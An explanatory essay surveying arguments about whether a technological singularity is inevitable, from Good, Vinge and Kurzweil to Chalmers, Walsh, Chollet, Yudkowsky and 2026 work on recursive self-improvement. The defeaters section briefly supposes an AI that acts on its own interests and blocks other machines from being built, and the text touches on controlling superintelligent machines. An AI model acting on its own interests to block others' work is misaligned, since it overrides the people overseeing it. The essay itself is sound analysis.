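# Is a Technological Singularity Inevitable? The Arguments and the Evidence

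## What is a technological singularity, and what would make it inevitable?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or control. Most versions of the idea concern artificial intelligence (AI). Machines that can design better machines would each build a more capable successor, until machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. Mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists have discussed the possibility since the 1950s, and some have said it is inevitable.

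Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was already in the singularity. He also described the transition as a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which would not qualify as a singularity under some older definitions. So whether a singularity is inevitable depends a good deal on the definition of "singularity", and just as much on the definition of "inevitable".

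### Where the word comes from

The earliest known use of the term is in a memorial essay, *John von Neumann*, in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend, the mathematician, about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He gave the subject one sentence and did not mention intelligent machines. The statistician I. J. Good introduced those in 1965, when he argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

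Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to intelligent machines, first in a 1983 magazine article and then in a paper for a NASA symposium. That paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought von Neumann had probably used the word to mean ordinary progress. For Vinge, the singularity was essentially the creation of minds greater than human ones, without which people would merely get a glut of technical riches.

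In a later talk, Vinge (2005) explained why he chose the word. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where regular behaviour breaks down, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. In physics, it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. He added that it is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", a point many later critics and enthusiasts have overlooked.

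The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005, Kurzweil Library), he defined the singularity as a future period, not a point, in which rapid technological change transforms human life irreversibly and people merge with their machines. He wrote that growth rates would stay finite and would look like a rupture only to people who had not enhanced their own minds.

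### Three senses of the word

By 2007, the word "singularity" stood for at least three different ideas. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished them in a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007) and gave each a modest form and a strong one.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean *accelerating change*. On this view, technological advances speed up later ones, so change comes faster now than it did five hundred years ago, and anyone who judges the future by the recent past will expect too little change. The strong form of this view holds that progress follows curves so smooth that forecasters can date the arrival of particular technologies, including AI.

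Vinge's idea of a *prediction horizon* is that once minds smarter than ours exist, the future becomes stranger than people can readily imagine. In the strong form of this idea, nobody can foresee anything about a world that superhuman minds shape. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong form with chess, where you would have to play as well as a champion program to know where it will move.

Good proposed the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, in which intelligence produces technology that in turn improves intelligence. In the strong form, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction past its critical point. The process then quickly produces superintelligence, meaning a machine far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

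Yudkowsky argued that the three ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. A forecaster who extends today's trend in chip speeds to 2099 makes detailed predictions about a period that is supposed to be unpredictable, and also assumes a steady pace that an explosion would break. The three ideas also call for different evidence. Historical trends are relevant to accelerating change but much less so to the horizon, which is a claim about the limits of human foresight and could hold even if machines improved slowly.

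Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature and found that the major groupings were these same three. Two of the remaining meanings cause more trouble than their popularity would suggest. Some writers use "singularity" for the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, when growth begins to slow. Anything that follows such a curve has an inflexion point, so a singularity in this sense is almost guaranteed, but it is nearly the opposite of runaway growth. The other meaning is infinite progress in finite time. Few people, if any, think this is plausible, but Sandberg found that the mathematical association had led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

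In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) adopted a three-part test from *Singularity Hypotheses* by Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) so that he had a more definite claim to argue against. A singularity hypothesis has to specify a quantity, claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and claim that this growth will lead to a break in human history. Thorstad chose the general intelligence of artificial agents as the quantity. For the size of the break, he looked to what advocates have in mind. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set a minimum of a hundred to a thousand times the human level, and the philosopher David Chalmers considered a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

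The test is difficult to apply even at its first step, because intelligence has no agreed unit and it is unclear what "a thousand times more intelligent" would mean. Economists often avoid the problem by choosing something they can already measure. William Nordhaus, whose definition appears in a survey by Cunningham (2026), *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, placed the singularity at the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, a dramatic but finite rate.

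### Growth with and without infinity

Exponential growth means a fixed doubling time. A quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and about a million times larger after twenty, but it never becomes infinite. Whether this growth is accelerating depends partly on how we measure it, because the yearly gain keeps rising while the percentage gain stays at 100 per cent. Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculated that intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold.

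Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and the total time is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2 years.

If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The first twenty multiply the quantity about a millionfold and are complete about one minute before the two years end. Growth can also speed up forever without reaching infinity. If the doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, so the quantity is finite at every date.

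| Length of successive doublings, in years | Time to grow 1,024-fold | Time to grow about a millionfold | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 ... | 10 years | 20 years | Never |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 ... | 2.93 years | 3.60 years | Never |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 ... | 1.998 years | 1.999998 years | 2 years |

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones call the middle case a Type I growth explosion and the last a Type II.

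A simple equation, one of several that Sandberg reviewed, covers the first and last rows. Let X be the stock of knowledge and let its rate of increase be

dX/dt = gXᵠ,

where g is a positive constant and the exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps in finding more. At φ = 1 growth is exponential. Below 1 it is slower than exponential. At any value above 1 the solution reaches infinity at a finite date, and φ = 2 gives exactly the halving pattern of the example. The excess over 1 can be small. With φ = 1.1 each doubling is only about 7 per cent shorter than the last, yet if the first takes a year the curve still becomes vertical after about fifteen.

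That date should not be taken literally. Some economists have excluded exponents above 1 from their models because infinite knowledge is impossible, but Sandberg thought this went too far. An equation can describe growth well for a time and then stop applying, and a predicted infinity may be a sign that a change of regime is coming. World population is the standard cautionary example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, in a way that looked exponential or even steeper. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which it became infinite in 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cited shows it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Evidence that something is accelerating today is therefore not evidence that it will keep accelerating through many more doublings.

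Progress can accelerate dramatically without becoming infinite. If a technology that normally doubles in power once a year doubled ten times in one year and then returned to its old pace, its power would stay finite, but people would have had one year to adjust to a decade of change. It therefore helps to distinguish two terms, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) do in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They use "intelligence explosion" only for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as people or computing power. They expect that self-sustaining acceleration could begin and later fizzle out.

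### When has self-improvement begun?

Arguments about AI improving AI use a few technical terms. A model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data. An agent is a model set up to act over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks for comparing models. Training compute is the number of computing operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.

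"Recursive self-improvement" usually means AI helping to make better AI, which then helps more. People agree on that much but differ on how strong the feedback must be for the term to apply. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, classified current uses of the term in a research note. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among others, apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The strictest definition, in Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, requires a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Clark has since distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies simply become more and more productive.

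Other proposed thresholds fall in between. Cunningham quotes one from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden: AI that could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems that think 30 times faster than a person. Ajeya Cotra defines "parity" as the point where removing the AI from a field would slow it more than removing all the people.

People who agree on the facts can therefore still disagree about whether self-improvement has begun. By Anthropic's count, its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, while people still set most of the goals. Someone who counts all feedback as recursive self-improvement will say it is plainly under way. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic looked at the company's numbers and wrote, "We are not there yet". Someone who requires self-sustaining acceleration would also say no, but for a different reason. Cunningham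 and colleagues made a rough calculation in September 2026 and found the feedback too weak to sustain acceleration, though it appeared to be strengthening.

Autonomy and acceleration can also occur separately. A laboratory with no human staff could slow down if each discovery were harder to find than the last, while a laboratory full of people could speed up every year because its tools kept improving. AI taking over more of research therefore does not settle whether runaway progress will follow. The METR researchers avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people confuse autonomy with acceleration, and instead ask how strong the feedback is.

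### What "inevitable" can mean

People who call the singularity inevitable may be making any of four claims, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

A singularity may be inevitable because it follows from premises about intelligence. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" come once there was a machine better than people at every intellectual activity. He inferred this from the fact that designing machines is one of those activities. Chalmers later set out a more careful argument of the same kind. If the reasoning is valid, a doubter has to find a false premise, and data about particular AI systems can't correct it.

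A narrower and more measurable claim is that a singularity may follow once AI can do AI research. In a 2025 paper that Cunningham quotes, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson hypothesize that systems able to replace the remote research staff of leading AI companies would trigger a runaway loop. Whether they would depends on how quickly research gets harder and on what else it needs, such as computing power. The hypothesis could be true even if no one ever builds such systems.

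A singularity may happen on the world's current path unless people prevent it. This forecast holds only if the research capability arrives and no natural obstacle stops the self-improvement loop. Favaro and Clark come close to this view without fully adopting it. They consider a stall in AI progress unlikely, but they write that full recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" and that the outcome depends on whether the trend continues and on what people choose to do if it does.

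Finally, a singularity may happen whatever people do. Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that even if every government understood and feared the threat, automation's economic and military advantages were so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. This claim is more about politics and competition than about machines, and a single durable agreement to stop would refute it.

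Even so, the claim is conditional. Vinge allowed that the brain might be as much as ten billion times more powerful than the computers of his day, in which case hardware progress could level off and nothing would ever "wake up". Twelve years later, he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future he could see without a catastrophe.

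## How does the argument from machines that design better machines work?

Most talk of an intelligence explosion relies on an argument that I. J. Good made in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and he thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

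Good was certain only of the step from the first ultraintelligent machine to the intelligence explosion, and that step needs the most support. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

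The first round of the argument nearly follows from its premises. If people built the machine, and the machine is a better designer than any person, it should be able to design something better than itself. This assumes that a better machine is possible and that a better designer could design it, rather than only design an equally good one with less effort. Later rounds also require the second machine to be better at design as well as more intelligent overall, and Good's definition does not fix how much better. If each improvement is much smaller than the last, the series can go on forever while the total improvement stays small. Good's premises also don't specify how long each round takes. A machine that needed forty years and a new chip industry to produce each successor would satisfy all of them, but nobody would call the result an explosion. Finally, Good moved from what the machine could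 design to what would happen, which is justified only if somebody wants the successor and has the means to build it.

### What Vinge and Yudkowsky added

Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the real world. Vinge argued that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run the test in their heads, and that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would gain a similar lead over people. He saw no reason why these machines would not create still more intelligent ones, on an even shorter time scale. He also thought superhuman intelligence could start in ways other than a single computer. Large networks might "wake up", people might work so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. He was more confident that one route would succeed because there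 were several.

The comparison with evolution is good evidence that thinking can be faster than natural selection. It is weaker evidence that a mind can easily improve itself, because people have long had this advantage and have not yet redesigned their own brains.

Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the same fact. He developed his version of the argument in 2008, in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson that later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy summarized Yudkowsky's vocabulary in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). A "cascade" is one development leading to another. A "cycle" is a repeating cascade in which the later gain helps the earlier process. An "insight" is new information that greatly increases the ability to find improvements. The history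 of human technology has many examples of all three, but the brain that does the improving has stayed much the same. Farming, science and computers all brought gains, but nobody could use those gains to build a larger brain or faster neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so Yudkowsky expected its growth to be much steeper than ours.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) noted that many people had come to "question Good's unquestionable". It restated the issue as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking ability an AI gains by using its present ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky compared this process to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Whether a reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies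 out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came from delayed decays. With the same k but no delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each return takes to arrive as well as on its size.

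Yudkowsky described three outcomes for AI:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computation. Millions of artificial von Neumanns do only slightly more than one, and life goes on much as before.
- In an "intelligence combustion", returns are just large enough to sustain growth. AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work, and the economy might come to double every month to every year, as Hanson had predicted.
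- In an "intelligence explosion", returns are large and arrive quickly, for instance because the AI can rewrite its own software without waiting for new chip factories. The first system to reach this point pulls far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky thought the explosion was the more likely outcome, partly because of how human brains evolved. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to improve. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and natural selection improving brains may have little in common with programs improving programs. He also admitted that Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance when the reactor would become self-sustaining, whereas nobody understood thinking that well. Good would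 have needed that understanding to justify writing "unquestionably", and neither he nor Yudkowsky had it.

### Chalmers's three premises

The most careful version of the argument is by Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. He wanted anyone who rejected the conclusion to have to say which premise was false. "AI" in his terms is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is superintelligence. The argument runs:

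1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will exist within centuries.

Every line holds only "absent defeaters", a qualification that turns out to matter a good deal.

Chalmers gave two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, scientists will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and a simulation that behaves like an intelligent person is AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He avoided disputes about consciousness by counting only behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

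Chalmers later gave the argument from evolution a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had objected that the evolution of intelligence might have required extraordinary luck. However rare intelligence is in the universe, any creatures who ask about its origin must live where it evolved, so our own existence is weak evidence of how hard it was to evolve.

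Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers called an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents can't get smarter children by reproducing better. Brain simulation isn't obviously extendible, since a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution are more promising. If one of them yields a human-level system, somebody can probably adjust it to get a slightly better one, which is all the premise requires.

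Some prominent sceptics accept this much. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh rejected a runaway singularity but predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. The main dispute is therefore about premise 3.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers defended premise 3 by mathematical induction, a method of proof in which each case establishes the next. AI₁ is the first machine that is above human level and smarter than its maker, AI₀, and δ (delta) is the gap between them. If every machine in the series can create a successor that is smarter by at least δ, then AI₁ leads to AI₂, AI₂ to AI₃ and so on, and enough of these steps add up to superintelligence.

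The induction relies on what Chalmers named the *proportionality thesis*: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also gave a version that does not mention intelligence. Take any ability G that we can measure, such as programming. Let G(x) be the amount of it that system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest amount that x could build into another system. The thesis is then that whenever a is better than b,

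G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose people score 100 for programming and the best machine they can build scores 110, which is 1.1 times as high. By the inequality, the best machine that this machine can build must score at least 1.1 times as high as the best that people can build, so it scores at least 121. The next scores at least 133.1, and the nth at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ, so scores improve a hundredfold within 49 generations. Chalmers needed the inequality to hold only until the machines were superintelligent.

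Some steps in his argument are true by definition. AI₁ is smarter than AI₀ because he defined it that way, and systems use their abilities "absent defeaters" because a defeater is whatever stops them from doing so. The other premises are empirical claims that scientists can simulate a brain, that the method that first yields AI is extendible, and that better machines are proportionately better designers.

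Chalmers offered fairly little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He suggested that a 10 per cent gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to many breakthroughs, and so to a next gain of more than 10 per cent. He also compared Turing with an average person, arguing that the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. The thesis requires that a somewhat better designer make another designer that is better again by at least the same proportion. This single striking case doesn't show that, because Turing's computer did not go on to design a better computer.

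### Gains that never stop and never add up

Total progress can remain small even if each machine designs a better one. In the table below, people start at 1 and each machine improves on its maker. The gain is always 10 per cent in the second column. In the third column, the gains are 10 per cent, 5 per cent, about 3.3 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, with the first gain divided by 2, 3, 4 and so on. In the last column, the gain starts at 10 per cent and halves each time.

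| Generations | Constant gains (10%, 10%, 10% ...) | Slowly shrinking gains (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% ...) | Halving gains (10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% ...) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.56 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| No limit on generations | No upper limit | No upper limit | 1.21 |

With halving gains, every machine is better than its maker, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the people who started the process. With slowly shrinking gains, ability has no upper limit, so a proof that machines can eventually surpass any level would be correct. But ability takes more than 600 generations to double and about 60 billion billion to grow a hundredfold. An argument for an explosion therefore has to show how large the later gains are, as well as that they occur.

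The halving sequence is Chalmers's own example of how the proportionality thesis might fail, and he called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity. The computer scientist Drew McDermott nevertheless presented the sequence as a flaw in the logic, arguing that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had fixed δ in advance, so the gains in his proof can't shrink below it. That makes the proof valid, but if real gains do shrink below δ, one of its premises is false.

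The gains from self-improvement do shrink in some cases. Yampolskiy described an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. He distinguished this from recursive self-improvement, in which a system also gets better at improving itself and, in theory, escapes diminishing returns. In 2015 he knew of no working software that did this. The compiler shows that gains from self-improvement can run out, but it is a poor guide to a machine that can invent a new method once the old one is exhausted. The wider evidence on whether research gets harder, which is central to Thorstad's case against the singularity, is more informative than such examples.

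Chalmers had a fallback argument, based on speed, in case intelligence gains shrank. He credited Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, with the argument for what he called a "speed explosion". If computers double in speed for every two years of design work, and the designers are machines running on the latest computers, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Speed would then follow the halving pattern described earlier and become infinite at a finite date, although physical limits would stop the increase first. Chalmers argued that even a limited rise in intelligence, combined with a large rise in speed, would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

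### Defeaters

Chalmers uses "defeater" for anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and he named three kinds. A *disaster*, such as a nuclear war, could destroy the technology. *Disinclination* means those who could build the next system do not want to. In *active prevention*, somebody uses the law, money or military force to stop them. The last two can apply to machines as well as to people. An AI+ might decide that creating a more intelligent successor was against its own interests, and might stop other machines from creating one.

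The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and was unimpressed. In a post for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way. That reading would make the conclusion almost empty, since anything happens unless something stops it. Chalmers ruled it out in the published paper. Diminishing returns, for instance, are not a defeater, because if gains shrink to nothing, the machines never had the required capacity and premise 3 is false.

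Resource limits are harder to classify. Chalmers listed them alongside disasters, and he noted that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or something else they need. But he admitted in a footnote that it is not always clear whether circumstances stop a system from using a capacity or mean that it never had the capacity. Suppose that each new machine could design a better one if it had ten times as many computer chips, and that nobody can make the chips. If the shortage counts as a defeater, Chalmers's conclusion remains true even though superintelligence never arrives, because the conclusion applies only when there are no defeaters. Anyone who uses the argument to forecast events therefore has to show separately that the resources will be available.

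Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. He considered the reply that a single AI+ strongly motivated to build its successor would make the singularity inevitable. He accepted that this might be right if such a machine came first, but thought that machines built before it might be able to control it. His argument does not support Vinge's view that competition would defeat any attempt to stop. Chalmers defended the conditional claim that if the three premises are true and nothing intervenes, there will be superintelligence. That is much weaker than saying a singularity is inevitable, and he concluded only that people should take the hypothesis very seriously.

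### Fast dogs, tipping points and learning to learn

Walsh gave six arguments against a singularity. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2018), Yampolskiy went through all six and reached similar conclusions, but gave more weight to the prediction that a singularity is likely. They disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because neither thinks the outcome is certain.

Walsh's "fast thinking dog" argument answers people who expect faster chips to produce an intelligence explosion. He argues that speed alone does not bring intelligence, and that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He took the idea from Vinge, who asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. Yampolskiy largely agreed with Walsh on this point. In his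 2015 paper, he wrote that more memory or a faster processor improves almost any system but doesn't make it better at improving itself, because that requires new algorithms.

This objection defeats an argument from speed alone. It doesn't affect Chalmers's main argument, because he stipulated that an increase in speed is not an increase in intelligence. It does weaken his fallback, though perhaps not by much. The dog can't play chess at any speed, but a machine that can already do useful research would finish the same work sooner if it ran faster, even if it had no ideas that a slower machine couldn't have.

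The "anthropocentric" argument is that human intelligence is one point on a wide spectrum, and there is no reason to think that runaway growth begins just above it. Advocates reply that we are the only animals able to design new intelligence. Walsh objected that this reply assumes its conclusion, that people are intelligent enough to build the machine that starts the process. Yampolskiy quoted von Neumann, who thought there was a critical size of complexity, below which the process of machines making machines degenerates and above which it can become explosive. This idea does not place the critical size at the human level. Chalmers agreed that a self-improving process could in principle start well below that level, and he offered our ability to program as some evidence that we have already reached the take-off point. Walsh conceded that a tipping point might exist somewhere. His objection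 therefore allows for runaway self-improvement but denies that human-level AI is guaranteed to set it off.

Walsh considered his "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest. Being good at a task is different from being good at improving your ability to do it. People can learn chess or French much more easily than they can learn to learn better, and raising one's IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a century ago. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but the resulting systems had not improved deep learning, and people had made every advance in the algorithms. Walsh asked why Chalmers thought we would be able to improve a learning algorithm soon after it had produced human-level AI.

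Progress since then has answered part of this objection. People have kept improving the methods, cutting the computing needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700, and AI systems now write much of the code used in AI research. The objection still applies to anyone who infers self-improvement from high scores on unrelated tasks. It doesn't refute Good's argument, because he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at *every* intellectual activity, which includes inventing learning algorithms. His definition assumes the ability that Walsh questions, so Walsh's point becomes a reason to doubt that anyone will build such a machine.

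Walsh's other three arguments concern limits. The first, discussed above, is that returns may diminish. The second is that physical laws or the complexity of intelligence itself may set a ceiling, and the third is that some problems are too hard for any computer, however much it improves. Walsh acknowledged that there is no reason to think the ceiling is either close to human intelligence or far above it. A ceiling would rule out infinite intelligence, which Chalmers's argument does not require, but it would rule out superintelligence only if it were close to the human level.

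### Does intelligence depend on its situation?

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning software, made a more fundamental objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quoted the essay and answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. Human intelligence is specialized in being human, as an octopus's is in being an octopus. A brilliant person raised in the jungle is only "a hairless ape", and people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, just as speeding up one conveyor belt does not speed up a factory. On this view, civilization as a whole creates AI, so a superhuman AI would be no better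 than a single person at designing its successor.

He supported the point about specialization with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the problems we actually face are only some of the possible ones, that they have patterns, and that some methods handle many more patterns than others. In his example, one program always puts the chance of heads at 73 per cent, which is perfect for a coin with that bias. Another uses Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After a few hundred tosses, the second program does almost as well as the first on the 73 per cent coin. It also learns to predict a coin that comes up heads 7 per cent of the time, for which the first program is useless. A person is more general still and will notice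 a repeating sequence such as heads, tails, tails. General intelligence in this sense is a matter of degree, and the theorem does not show that people have the highest degree possible.

Yudkowsky replied to the point about high IQs that all human brains are very similar, so the differences among us show little about what other kinds of mind could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee does not build rockets, but humans, who are also primates, have reached the Moon. His main example of a mind outdoing a culture was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself for three days, without human games, and surpassed everything people had learned about it. This refutes the general claim that one system can't outdo an accumulated human tradition. It is weaker evidence that a system could do the same in science. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could play as many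 games as needed and get a definite result from each. Most research produces slower and more ambiguous results, some of which require expensive experiments.

Chollet made a stronger point when he wrote that if only one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky agreed that bottlenecks exist, but argued that clever agents find ways around them and that nobody had shown them to be severe enough to prevent rapid progress. He imagined researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers ran at normal speed, and guessed that their progress might be 50 times faster, which would still be an enormous gain. Both men accept that intelligence needs experience and equipment, but they disagree about how much.

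Their exchange about history is less favourable to Yudkowsky. Chollet claimed that self-improving systems such as science and the economy progress at a roughly linear pace. Yudkowsky answered that world economic output refutes this because it grows exponentially. It does, but in his 2013 paper he used that same growth to argue for combustion, the case in which returns are just large enough to sustain growth without an explosion. He also broadly agreed that recent science had been linear and blamed human bureaucracies, without showing that they were the cause. Chollet did not establish that an explosion is impossible, and Yudkowsky said at the outset that he was not trying to make the full case for one.

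### Is there one thing called intelligence?

The argument seems to need a scale on which each machine scores higher than the last. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that there is one. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no principled way to decide how much each one counts. Different but equally reasonable weightings would give the same machine very different scores. If we can't rank minds from less to more intelligent, intelligence isn't a quantity that can grow exponentially.

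Even if intelligence can be measured on a scale, whether its growth looks like an explosion or steady progress may depend on the units. Chalmers and Walsh both pointed out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

This is the most damaging conceptual objection to Good's wording, and it defeats the claim that "intelligence" in general will explode. Chalmers anticipated it. His version needs only some ability, G, that machines can pass on in increasing amounts, and a second ability, H, that people care about and that rises when G does. G might be programming and H some kind of scientific reasoning. Programming ability is also hard to measure, but much less so than intelligence as a whole.

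This move adds an empirical premise, that G and H rise together. Chalmers thought many abilities would turn out to be linked closely enough, but he called this a substantive open question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give some reason for doubt. They expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman ability in some areas and poor performance in others, including surprising mistakes within the areas where it excels. Abilities that go together in people, such as solving IQ puzzles and coping with everyday life, need not go together in machines. An explosion in programming ability might then leave machines no better at deciding which experiments are worth running.

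## Does the history of accelerating technology point to a singularity?

Kurzweil based his argument on the history of technology, whereas Good and Chalmers reasoned from what a clever enough machine could do. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that each generation of tools helps people build the next, so technology improves by a steady or rising percentage rather than a steady amount. He traced this pattern from the first living cells to the microchip, and thought people "would have to repeal capitalism" to stop it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, describes the law as his reason for calling the singularity inevitable rather than just likely.

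### From cheaper computing to 2045

Kurzweil's main chart shows how much computing speed $1,000 could buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 machines, starting with the calculators used in the 1890 US census. Exponential growth is a straight line on the chart's logarithmic scale, but the trend curves upward, which means growth was faster than exponential. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

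He explained the curve with a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and better computers help people learn faster, so

dW/dt = kW,

which is ordinary exponential growth. To make the line curve, he assumed that spending on computation, N, also grows exponentially and speeds up learning:

dW/dt = kNW.

Doubling times now shrink, but the total is still finite at every date. (The formula Kurzweil printed mistakenly simplifies to an exponential of t², but his assumptions lead to the "double exponential" he described.) The extra acceleration comes entirely from the growing budget. If spending stopped rising, doubling times would stop shrinking, so this is not a model of self-sustaining acceleration.

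Kurzweil's other evidence is the shrinking time between milestones. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, and the World Wide Web spread within a decade. He estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every ten years, and that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Doubling every ten years gives only about 14,800, but he assumed that the doubling time would also shrink.

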